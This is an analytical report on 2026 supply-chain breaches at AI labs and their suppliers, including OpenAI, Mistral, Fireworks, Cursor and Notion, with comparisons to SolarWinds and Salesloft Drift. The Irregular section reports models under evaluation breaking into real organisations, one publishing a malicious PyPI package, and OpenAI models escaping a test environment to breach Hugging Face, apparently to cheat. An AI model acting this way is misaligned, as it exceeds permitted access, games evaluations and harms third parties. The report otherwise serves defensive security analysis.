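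Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those compromised. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, describes unauthorised access to a limited subset of the internal source code repositories the two employees could open, and attempts to extract credentials from those repositories. OpenAI confirmed that "only limited credential material" was taken and that no other information or code was affected.

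OpenAI isolated the devices and accounts involved, ended the users' sessions, temporarily restricted the release of code and rotated every credential in the affected repositories. Rotating all of them mattered because the Trivy team's incomplete rotation had let the same group keep its access in March. Speed mattered too, because TeamPCP has started exploring victims' systems within 24 hours of confirming that a stolen credential works, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI says that it acted immediately, but it does not give the times of infection, detection or rotation. It found no misuse of the credentials and no further access by the intruders.

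The same repositories contained signing certificates. OpenAI's account first lists those for iOS, macOS and Windows, and later adds Android. It is unclear whether the intruders copied them. SecurityWeek refers to "the stolen certificates", while The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes the keys as corrupted. OpenAI says only that its signing keys were "impacted" and that it was replacing the certificates as a precaution. A signing key is a kind of credential, so the "limited credential material" could include one. In April OpenAI judged theft of the certificate unlikely and gave reasons, but it offered no such judgement in May.

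OpenAI re-signed its applications on all four platforms. Only Mac users had to update, and they had until 12 June. This was their second forced update in about two months. Apple's systems use signing certificates to recognise trusted software, as AppleInsider notes, so older copies could stop working once OpenAI revoked the certificate exposed in May. That certificate had replaced the one exposed in March, which OpenAI had been due to finish revoking only three days before the TanStack attack.

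The two employees could open only some of the repositories, which limited the damage. OpenAI found no sign that the intruders had reached its production systems, which suggests the boundary between those systems and its office computers held. Apple's notarization, which OpenAI does not control, also limited what anyone could do with a stolen Mac signing key.

OpenAI kept signing keys in those repositories, so an intruder on either of two ordinary work devices could potentially have reached the keys for four platforms. If OpenAI had stored the keys where only the signing job could read them, the malicious package could still have run on the devices without exposing them. It isn't clear from the accounts whether the stored keys were encrypted or why they were there, so the exposure may have been smaller than it looks.

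### Why the cooldown had not reached the two devices

OpenAI says it sped up several defences after the Axios incident. It tightened the protection of credentials in its build pipeline, added settings such as minimumReleaseAge to its package managers, and installed software to check the provenance of new packages. It was rolling these out in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

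The two incidents are close to a before-and-after test of the cooldown at one lab. In March the signing job had no cooldown, and a package a few hours old got in. By May some machines had the new settings, and a malicious package got into two that didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the cooldown was not the only difference between the cases.

| | Axios, March | TanStack, May |
|---|---|---|
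| How attackers published the tampered code | Took over a maintainer's account | Exploited the project's publishing process |
| Suspected attacker | UNC1069 | TeamPCP |
| Where the code ran at OpenAI | A signing job | Two employees' devices |
| Cooldown on that system | None | Not yet installed |
| Signing keys within reach | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| What left OpenAI | Probably nothing | Limited credential material |

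Evidence that the cooldown worked would have to come from machines that had it, and OpenAI says almost nothing about those machines. It does not say how many devices had the new settings, or whether any of them tried to install the malicious packages while they were available.

How strongly the two infections support the cooldown depends on how many of OpenAI's devices still lacked the new settings. Suppose the cooldown did nothing and every device was equally likely to be hit. If half the devices lacked the settings, the chance that both infected devices would come from that half is one half times one half, or 25%. If one in ten lacked them, the chance falls to 1%, and the infections would be strong evidence that the cooldown works. If nine in ten lacked them, it rises to 81%, and the infections would be almost no evidence. The infections would also be weaker evidence if the two devices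 belonged to colleagues who install the same packages and receive updates together.

The way a cooldown works is the better argument for OpenAI's statement. A researcher found the TanStack versions within 20 minutes, so a minimum age of one day would have given OpenAI ample time to hear about them. This argument doesn't depend on how many devices had the setting, but it assumes that the setting applied to the tool that made the download, that nobody had exempted TanStack, and that the minimum age was long enough. OpenAI has not published the length of its cooldown.

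The cooldown doesn't depend on who published a version or how, so it would have blocked both the Axios release from a hijacked account and the TanStack releases from a compromised publishing process. A provenance check might have been less reliable against the TanStack releases, because their signed statements of origin could have been accurate if the malicious versions came from TanStack's genuine process.

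OpenAI benefits somewhat from this explanation, because a phased rollout implies that the company already knew the remedy and was applying it, which is more reassuring than a gap it had never thought of. But in giving the explanation, OpenAI also admitted that nearly six weeks after the first incident, devices that could open repositories containing signing keys still lacked a setting it considered sufficient to stop the attack. The explanation is more believable because a company trying only to look good would have had reason to leave that out.

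No outsider has published the comparison. OpenAI hired a forensic firm for each incident, but its accounts omit the firms' names and do not reproduce their findings. An outside investigator could settle much of the uncertainty with three facts: what share of devices had the cooldown on 11 May, how many of those devices requested a malicious version, and which credentials were exfiltrated.

### Mistral: from customer to carrier

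The same campaign hit Mistral, a French AI lab. Mistral (2026) reported that a developer's device was involved and that an automated worm had led to the publication of tampered versions of its software development kits on npm and PyPI. Customers install these packages so that their programs can use Mistral's models. The TanStack breach had thus made a downstream lab a source of malicious code for its own customers. OpenAI found no sign of this in its own case.

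The npm versions went up at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), and Mistral says they were removed between one and two o'clock the next morning. They did no harm, but only because the attackers had mistakenly made the malicious code depend on a file that wasn't there. The single PyPI version worked on Linux, collecting credentials from machines that loaded it, and stayed up for two to four hours. A customer with a one-day cooldown on new releases would have avoided both the npm and PyPI versions.

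Mistral reported in its advisory that it had found no impact on its "global infrastructure", and it closed its investigation on 14 May. But it also confirmed to the press that the intruders had compromised a codebase management system, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said that the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. The two statements are compatible only if Mistral does not count the codebase management system as part of its global infrastructure.

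TeamPCP claims to have taken far more. It advertised 450 repositories for $25,000, containing about five gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models, and threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them within a week. TechRadar's summary treats the theft as a fact, but Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that no public evidence had confirmed that the files were authentic. The price is low for a major lab's working code, so the files may be less valuable than advertised, though TeamPCP may have just wanted a quick sale.

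If the claim is true, Mistral's breach fully reached the third level, including source code. According to Mistral, the intruders got into a system that holds some of its code, but not its most important code.

### The labs that have said nothing

News coverage of the two attacks includes no comparable account from Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The Hacker News mentions Google as an investigator and Meta only because it paused its work with Mercor. Reporters may have missed a disclosure, such as a customer notice or a securities filing, so the lack of a reported one is weak evidence that these labs escaped the attacks.

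Anthropic had a different kind of npm incident at the time of the Axios attack. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*, a packaging mistake published the full source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Five days earlier, on 26 March, a wrongly configured content system had left nearly 3,000 documents public, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Both exposures were caused by Anthropic's own errors, not by a breach at a supplier.

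Some of the labs that have not commented publicly could easily have been exposed. At Axios's average download rate, developers would have downloaded it about 1.8 million times in the three hours the tampered versions were available, though many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

GitHub was also affected. According to Notebookcheck, its security chief, Alexis Wales, told customers that GitHub had no evidence of impact on their information stored outside its internal repositories, but some of those repositories contain excerpts of support conversations. Wales promised to notify any customers GitHub found to be affected.

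OpenAI and Mistral both had a practical reason to disclose their incidents. OpenAI needed millions of people to update their Mac applications before the old certificates stopped working, and Mistral had to warn customers who might have installed a malicious package. A lab that found the same malware on an employee's laptop, rotated its credentials and saw no effect on its products would not have had to tell the public. Public reports therefore probably over-represent incidents that affected signing keys or published software, and we can't tell from them how often a cooldown or a well-separated build pipeline stopped a package before it caused an incident that needed disclosing.

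## Case reports: hosting, login, analytics and evaluation firms

OpenAI could have kept the tampered packages out by changing settings on its own machines. Customers of a hosted service have less control because they send their data, and often a credential, to machines the supplier runs. If an intruder breaks into those machines, customers may find out only when the supplier tells them.

### Fireworks AI: two breaches in October 2026

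Fireworks AI runs open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, and sells other companies access to them. It also helps customers train their own models. Its website lists more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Its customers include Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

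On 6 October Fireworks discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The security engineer David (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test models, in a limited number of accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in those settings. Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained its internal credentials.

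In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, data sets or inference traffic. After investigating further with help from Unit 42, the investigations team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it announced on 9 November that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. It said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

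By then Fireworks had suffered another breach, this time through a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October and the next day used it to reach the machines and run their own work on them, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The breach reportedly involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter.

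Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, in which thieves use or resell someone else's paid access and the victim gets the bill. Greig cites investigators at Google and Mandiant who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations. The financial motive explains why an intruder would look for stored keys, but it does not explain the copying of data sets and unfinished models as well. Claims Journal notes that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later breach.

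*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on a Chinese technology news site, gives the most detailed summary of Fireworks' repairs. Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions, narrowed the network routes between its systems and moved some training work into an isolated environment. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading data sets themselves. Since 25 October it has seen no successful intrusion into the systems that serve customers.

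According to 杨, Fireworks has found no sign that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service, which by default stores neither. This makes the finding more believable than a bare statement of "no evidence", because an intruder who arrives later cannot copy data that Fireworks never stored. The customers that reported losses had given Fireworks either data to store or a key to stored data.

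### Uber: a login that raised no alarm

A cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks contained drivers' licence details. On 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read them without triggering Uber's alerts, according to David's summary of the company's notice to US state authorities. As with the contractor's login in the Mythos Preview case, the account was authorised to have this access.

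Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, writes that Uber confirmed the supplier was Fireworks but has not given a total for the people affected. In filings in three states, Uber reported 7,870 people: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. It also notified residents of California and Illinois without giving a number, so the total is probably higher.

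A customer's safety can depend on how quickly its supplier responds to a breach. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began containing it, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks the same day. If these dates are right, the theft might not have happened had Fireworks cancelled every exposed credential or warned Uber on 6 October. But Fireworks may not yet have known which customers' credentials the intruder held, and if Uber had issued the credentials itself, only Uber could cancel them.

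The separate environment was a form of segmentation, and neither David nor Stan reports that the intruder moved from it into the rest of Uber. However, segmentation could not protect the data Uber had put inside the environment. Stan finds it unclear why a company that runs AI models held drivers' licence details.

### Cursor: passwords in old records

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area that Cursor used to share data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of programmers' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. Most of the records dated from 2025, and all came from customers who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Cursor's terms allowed it to train models on these records.

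Cursor had limited the key to reading one storage area, but a few of the records there contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed this way. Starting with these credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used and found archived source code, support emails, usage figures, summaries of some conversations with the coding agent, and more credentials that customers had sent to the support team.

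On 29 October the attacker used a credential from this material to tamper with software that Cursor was delivering to its users. Cursor's editor accepts extensions, which are add-ons made by other companies. Its extension marketplace takes them from a public collection called Open VSX and caches copies so that users can download them quickly. The attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly in the cache, so they never appeared in Open VSX.

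Rojas (2026) points out in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copies carried Anthropic's genuine identifier, so a programmer who checked the publisher's name would have seen the right one. The copies stayed available for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions during that time, but Cursor has not said how many installed them.

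The malicious code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, issued the same day, this would have failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked the administrator rights it needed. The code did send the attacker details about the machine, and Cursor warned that removing the extension might not be enough to clean it. As with Mistral's npm packages in May, the attackers' mistakes limited the harm as much as any defence did. Cursor first named one malicious version and later added a second, so some users who checked their machines on the first day may have looked for the wrong one.

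Cursor could have prevented the chain of compromises by removing every credential from the records it shared, or by deleting old records. Restricting the key's permissions further would have helped little, because the attacker needed only read access to find a password. Cursor has since added scanning for stored credentials and, where possible, restricted the locations from which its suppliers' services accept a login.

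Faster credential rotation might also have helped. Cursor's numbered account lists the discovery of unauthorised activity before the tampering of 29 October, but does not date it. If the list is chronological, Cursor was already cancelling credentials when the attacker published the extension. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on 1 November, which its defences blocked.

The attacker never accessed the separate code-hosting system from which Cursor releases its application, and no release signing keys were exposed. The repositories the attacker reached were archived and not used in production. In May, by contrast, OpenAI's signing keys were in repositories accessible from two ordinary work devices. Cursor had protected its application better than its marketplace, although the marketplace also delivered code that ran on customers' computers.

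Anthropic's name and product helped to spread the malicious extension, but Cursor and Microsoft both say that it did not come from Anthropic. Microsoft, whose own extension store did not carry the files, added that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised, Rojas reports.

Whether a frontier lab was affected depends partly on whether Cursor counts as part of one. Cursor's update lists Grok Bot and "all other SpaceX SI products" among the company's "other products", which it says the incident did not affect. Grok is the model family of xAI, a frontier lab, so Cursor appears to belong to the same group as xAI. No other frontier lab has said that the Fireworks breaches reached it.

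### Notion: a slow count of what was lost

Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product. It also used Fireworks to categorize conversations with its AI assistant for a feature that showed customers how their staff used AI. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data. Notion examined the set and found only artificial test data, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

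Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November, though it then had no sign that any customer was affected. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved. The final data set, which Fireworks confirmed on 8 November, included transcripts of chats with Notion's assistant from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion told the affected customers the next day.

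In the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or where they came from. This limits the harm, although a transcript's content can still reveal its author. Notion advised affected customers to rotate any credentials they had pasted into a chat. Credentials pasted into chats also let the attacker go further at Cursor.

No intruder entered Notion's systems, so this was a common exposure and not a cascade. Disconnecting quickly was still sensible because it removed any remaining access, and the deletion reduced what a later intruder could take. Neither step could affect copies that someone had already made. Fireworks first contacted Notion nine days after its second breach and almost four weeks after its credential breach.

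It is uncertain which of the two breaches exposed which customer's data. The dates tie Uber's loss to the credential breach, but neither Cursor nor Notion has named the breach that affected it. David observes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. The link to Fireworks is firm because each company confirmed its own losses and named Fireworks as the source, but the route inside Fireworks remains unclear.

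### Mixpanel: OpenAI's user records

In November 2025 an intruder got into part of the systems of Mixpanel, an analytics firm whose hosted tools record how people use a website. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the site where programmers manage their paid access to OpenAI's models, and the data set the intruder exported included some of these programmers' records.

OpenAI confirmed the exposure on 26 November, a day after Mixpanel gave it the affected data and more than two weeks after Mixpanel discovered the intruder. The records contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and each person's browser and operating system. OpenAI said that no one had breached its own systems and that the data included no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

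Almost all of this protection came from OpenAI's choice not to send customers' chats or keys to Mixpanel, which didn't need them for analytics. The intruder therefore could not take them from there. The records would still have helped a fraudster write a convincing request for a password, and OpenAI warned its users to expect such messages.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced wider security reviews of its other suppliers. Dropping Mixpanel prevented further data loss through that company, but the intruder still had the data already copied.

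### Keys and logins held for many customers

Braintrust, whose platform companies use to test and monitor their AI applications, had a breach in May 2026 that resembles the first one at Fireworks. Intruders entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and compromised the AI provider keys that customers had stored there, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day urging them to replace the keys.

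A day is quick for these cases, and the warning let customers make the stolen keys useless by replacing them. Stolen transcripts and identity documents can't be fixed that way. The keys were for AI providers' commercial services, so they would have let a thief run up a customer's bill, or possibly see some of its stored data, without entering the provider's internal systems.

Three more companies disclosed hacks in the autumn: WorkOS, which provides login services for business software; Northflank, which hosts customers' applications; and Trigger.dev, which runs customers' background tasks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported all three on 4 November, at a time when thieves were harvesting access tokens for AI models and using AI tools to automate their attacks. No frontier lab has said that any of the three incidents affected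 it.

The three disclosures came within weeks of the breaches at Fireworks, but the timing is poor evidence that one group was responsible. Greig cites Google's finding that several separate groups in different regions carry out LLMjacking, and that some only break in and hand the access to others who resell it.

The danger that a breach at a login service poses to its customers depends mainly on how much access the intruder gained. An intruder who copies the supplier's sales contacts has taken some business records, but one who can issue valid logins could enter customers' systems as if they were staff. A lab that used such a service would need the supplier's logs, or its own, to find out which had happened.

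### Irregular: one fault in several labs' tests

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, caused harm through its own mistake, whereas the suppliers described so far were compromised by intruders. In its tests, a model attacks practice targets on machines that are supposed to have no internet connection. Some of the machines were connected, and models from several labs reached real organisations' systems.

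*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three such incidents at the end of July 2026. Its models, which had been told they had no internet access, got into real organisations through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. In one case, a model built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had compromised a website that shared a name with the practice target. In early August, Meta confirmed an incident of its own.

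An Irregular spokesperson called the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The common cause is unusually well supported because the company at fault has admitted it and all three labs have confirmed Irregular's involvement. OpenAI described a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which would make Anthropic partly responsible for checking what it had agreed.

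The same fault may also have affected Google. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Martin's article was published a month earlier and does not mention Google, so it does not establish whether the same fault was responsible. Irregular, whose investigation was still under way, declined to tell Martin whether other clients had been affected.

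The models' own behaviour also contributed. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated, but Anthropic described its model as going to "extensive lengths" over the PyPI package. By September, Anthropic counted four incidents. In an assessment that month, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A more cautious model might have stopped when it noticed that the target was a real business, but closing the open connection would have prevented the harm whatever the model did.

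Three labs with large security teams ran into the same fault because each relied on Irregular's description of its test machines. A lab could have checked that description by trying to reach an outside address from a test machine before the model started. Only Irregular could see that the problem affected several clients, and warning them all after the first discovery might have helped the others avoid it. It is unclear whether there was time to do so, because Martin does not date the individual tests.

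No intruder entered a lab in these cases, and the labs lost no data or models. The harm fell on outside organisations that had no contract with anyone involved. Stricter login controls at the labs would not have protected them. Protecting them required segmentation that stopped the test machines from reaching outside networks.

Harm can also spread from a lab to a supplier. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 its models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders accessed some internal data sets and several service credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

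### Where the cases fall on the scale

The five levels of outcome describe what an intruder could take from a lab. Most of these victims are not labs, but the levels also measure how close each breach came to what a lab most wants to protect.

| Case | What the supplier held | What the intruder reached | Who confirmed it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks and Uber | Access to a cloud environment built for it | Drivers' licence details | Uber | 1 |
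| Fireworks and Notion | Chat transcripts and test data | Transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces | Notion | 1 |
| Fireworks and Cursor | A key to stored records of coding sessions | The records, then archived source code, then the marketplace cache | Cursor | 2 and part of 3 |
| Fireworks and unnamed customers | Data sets and models in training | Some data sets and incomplete models | Fireworks | 2, possibly part of 5 |
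| Mixpanel and OpenAI | Usage records of programmers | Names, email addresses and account identifiers | OpenAI | 1 |
| Braintrust | Customers' keys for AI providers | The keys | Braintrust | None |
| WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev | Logins, applications and background tasks | Nothing that a lab has reported | Each firm, for its own hack | Not placed |
| Irregular | Test machines running labs' models | No intruder; models reached outside systems | Irregular and three labs | None |
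| Hugging Face | Shared models and internal data | Some internal data sets and credentials | Hugging Face and OpenAI | 2 |

Cursor is the hardest case to assign to a level. The attacker reached source code, which belongs to the third level, though the code was archived and the signing keys stayed safe. But in one way the outcome was worse than that level suggests, because the attacker delivered malicious software through Cursor's marketplace without a signing key.

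Braintrust doesn't fit the fourth level because that level concerns unreleased models. A stolen customer key gives access to a model that anyone can pay to use, so the customer bears the cost and no lab secret is exposed. A breach like Braintrust's would reach the fourth level if the supplier held keys to a model still under test, as the case of the evaluation contractor's login to Anthropic's models showed.

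### Whether anyone has taken weights through a supplier

No public report shows that an intruder obtained a frontier lab's model weights through a supplier. The nearest case is Fireworks' loss of "incomplete models", which Stan describes as unfinished model weights. Fireworks confirmed the loss against its own interest, so there is little doubt that something of the kind happened.

It is less certain what the intruder got. An incomplete model could be one that a customer was still training, which the thief could run but which would be weaker than the final version. It could also be one for which the intruder copied only some of the files, which might be useless without the rest. Fireworks has not named the customers concerned. Many of its customers adapt open models, whose original weights are already public, so theft of those models would expose only the customer's changes and whatever they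 reveal about its data.

Cursor is one possible owner, since it used Fireworks for training as well as inference. Cursor does not say whether the attacker took model weights, which is weak evidence either way, and any of Fireworks' other customers could be the owner.

The Fireworks case shows that an intruder at a hosting firm can reach model weights, at least unfinished ones. It is weak evidence about the risk to a frontier lab's weights, because a lab might negotiate stronger protection for a finished model than Fireworks gave to customers' work in progress. The lack of any such report about a lab is not very reassuring, since a lab whose weights were copied might have no customers to notify.

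## Comparisons: organisations hit by the same attack with different defences

Cursor's account shows how an intruder got from Fireworks to Cursor's marketplace, but not how a company with tighter controls would have fared. Attacks that hit many organisations at once give a partial answer. The intruders use the same tampered software, or tokens stolen from the same supplier, against all of them, so differences in outcome are more likely to come from differences between the victims. Some of these organisations were barely harmed, and a few have published why.

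Such a comparison is still much weaker evidence than an experiment. Intruders may ignore most of the organisations they could enter, so an organisation with no defences can escape harm. Companies with good segmentation may also have larger security teams and better logs, which could be why they did well. Most of the evidence comes from post-mortems written by the victims, who chose what to include.

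### How segmentation limits an intruder

Different forms of segmentation act at different points in an attack. One form restricts where a credential works. Many services can accept a supplier's token only from internet addresses that the supplier has declared as its own, so a thief who copies the token can't use it from anywhere else. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also describes a stricter version, which uses cryptography to tie the token to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless on the thief's own machine. Okta sells login services, so it has a commercial interest in such controls.

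A narrow scope limits what a credential can access, wherever someone uses it. Cursor's key for Fireworks, for example, could only read one storage area. Whoever holds a token with administrator rights, by contrast, can usually reach everything and can often change the rules too.

Blocking outbound traffic works after malicious code is running, because the code usually has to contact its operators to receive instructions or send them what it has collected. A firewall can refuse every outgoing connection except those a machine needs for its work. The US National Security Agency and NIST, the government's standards body, both recommend this. CISA (2021), the US agency responsible for the cybersecurity of civilian government networks, agreed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden.

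Anyone who can alter software while it is being built can attack everyone who installs it. To protect their customers as well as themselves, some companies build software on machines that staff computers cannot access, with separate accounts and credentials. Aqua Security separates its commercial scanner from the open-source Trivy project in this way.

Holding less data at the supplier, as OpenAI did with Mixpanel, still helps when an intruder has full control of the supplier's machines.

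### SolarWinds: 18,000 recipients and about 100 victims

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019 and in February 2020 began putting malicious code into a file that went out with Orion updates. Customers could download the tampered updates from late March to early June. On a customer's machine, the code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information and sent it to the intruders, who decided whether to go further.

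The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, and no one found the campaign until November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered update. A cooldown of a few days would have kept out the malicious packages of 2026 but not these updates. A customer's safety depended on what the code could reach inside and outside its network.

Few of the recipients suffered a further intrusion. MeriTalk reported that Anne Neuberger, the White House official leading the response, said in February 2021 that about 18,000 entities had downloaded the malicious updates and that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, described the intruders' access to files and email at these organisations as complete. SolarWinds similarly estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received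 the update and that the intruders pursued fewer than 100 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

By Neuberger's figures, about 0.6% of the recipients suffered a serious intrusion. The true share could be higher, because some customers may have downloaded the update without installing it. It could also be lower, because some of the intrusions may not have involved Orion. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes break-ins in the same campaign that began with guessed passwords or poorly protected administrator accounts.

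This low share is not evidence that segmentation protected the other 99.4%, because the intruders chose whom to pursue. CISA believed they mainly wanted sensitive government communications and further ways into technology suppliers, so most recipients were probably of no interest to them.

Wyden had asked CISA whether a firewall that blocked outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malware. CISA replied by letter that it would, and that it had seen victim networks with this configuration that blocked the connection attempts and "had no follow-on exploitation". SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers didn't need to connect to unknown servers, so the restriction would have caused most customers little trouble.

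CISA did not say how many such networks it had seen, which makes it harder to rule out luck. If the intruders picked 0.6% of recipients at random, ten networks that blocked the traffic would have had a 94% chance of all escaping even if the block did nothing. For a hundred networks, that figure would still be about 54%. The chance would be lower for government agencies, which the intruders preferred, but a few networks could plausibly have escaped by luck.

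The order of events is stronger evidence than the count. The code first reported to the intruders, who then chose their targets from those reports. A network that blocked the first report never appeared on the intruders' list, and they had no channel for directing the code there. This argument holds however many networks had the block, but it depends on the firewall having blocked every route out, which CISA's investigators could check from the blocked attempts.

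CISA itself cautioned that the measure does not work against all types of intrusion and may not be feasible for some agencies. Security experts told SC Magazine that blocking outbound traffic alone would not have protected organisations from these intruders. They are probably right, since the same group also got in by guessing passwords, without using Orion.

Wyden also asked what percentage of agencies had segmented their internal networks, but CISA had no data. Without that figure, no one can compare the agencies that had segmented their networks with those that had not. House Oversight Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that six agencies could not generate and keep enough records to determine what had happened on their networks, and SC Magazine reports that only nine could say with confidence whether the activity was present or absent. An agency that found no intrusion might therefore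 have lacked the logs that would show one.

CISA told organisations to treat an infected server as compromised if it had stopped signalling to the intruders before 14 December 2020 and the defenders could not explain why, because the intruders might have moved to another channel.

CISA's rules for using Orion again show how much weight it gave to these boundaries. Its first order, on 13 December, was to disconnect the product, a step it called the only known remedy at the time. *ED 21-01*, as updated in January 2021, let agencies run a clean version if they blocked all traffic between the Orion servers and the public internet and kept on-premises Orion servers from using cloud accounts. The second condition addressed how the intruders had used Orion's wide privileges to take over the systems that verify users' identities, and from there read email in the cloud.

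### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens, more than 700 customers

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the chatbot to each company's other services, mainly Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. In August 2025 intruders got into Drift's cloud environment and stole those tokens, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body. The intruders used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to query the companies' records. Okta says more than 700 organisations were affected.

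Okta was also a Drift customer, and the intruders held a working token for its Salesforce records. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company searched its logs after hearing of the breach and found only failed attempts to use the token. They failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept the token only from approved IP addresses, and the intruders were connecting from elsewhere. Okta later matched the attempts to technical details Google's investigators had published about the attackers.

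This is better evidence than the SolarWinds figures. The intruders had chosen Okta and tried the token, so Okta didn't escape because they lacked interest in it. The logs also show which control blocked them. Okta may well differ from the victims in many other ways, but those differences would have been tested only if the address check had let the intruders through.

Companies without such a block, or with an incomplete one, fared worse. Zscaler, a network security company, lost commercial information and the text of some support cases, according to CyberScoop. Cyber Daily quotes Tanium, another security company, as saying that the attackers had obtained its credentials from Drift and "may have been able to access" its Salesforce data. At Elastic, a search software company, the attackers browsed an email inbox that contained some customers' credentials, according to IronCore Labs.

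None of these companies was careless by the standards of its industry, and several sell security products. Trend Micro lists Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Proofpoint among the companies that confirmed they were affected. It also names SpyCloud, which had stopped using Salesloft before the attack. Its Salesloft token had apparently never been switched off, so Salesloft could still open its records.

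Monitoring seldom helped. The queries came from an integration the customers had approved, and the Cloud Security Alliance says they were indistinguishable from the chatbot's normal activity. Uber's alerts didn't fire for a similar reason when someone used Fireworks' valid credentials a year later. An address restriction has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on whether a query looks suspicious.

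Other Drift customers could have used this control, since Salesforce supports it and, according to Okta, Salesloft had declared its IP addresses before the attack. But setting it up takes a lot of work. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the company had configured the permitted range by hand, and CyberScoop notes that the work needs help from every supplier in the chain. Okta also had to route its own staff through a private network with fixed addresses so that the rule would not lock them out. Many other services don't offer such a rule.

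Okta benefits from telling this story. Both of its articles promote an industry standard that it helped to launch, and it was announcing good news in a week when its competitors were announcing breaches. However, the control that worked is a Salesforce feature, which Okta doesn't sell, and this makes the account more credible. A more serious limitation is that Okta is a single case. Judging how reliable the restriction is in general would require knowing how many of the 700 victims had it and lost data anyway.

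A second attack gives a little more evidence. Starting in late October 2025, intruders broke into Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, and again used stolen tokens to enter customers' Salesforce records. Okta refers to more than 200 organisations in this case. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and reports that the same controls protected it, but it doesn't mention any attempt to use its Gainsight token, so the intruders may not have tried.

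### Cloudflare after the Okta breach: what held and what did not

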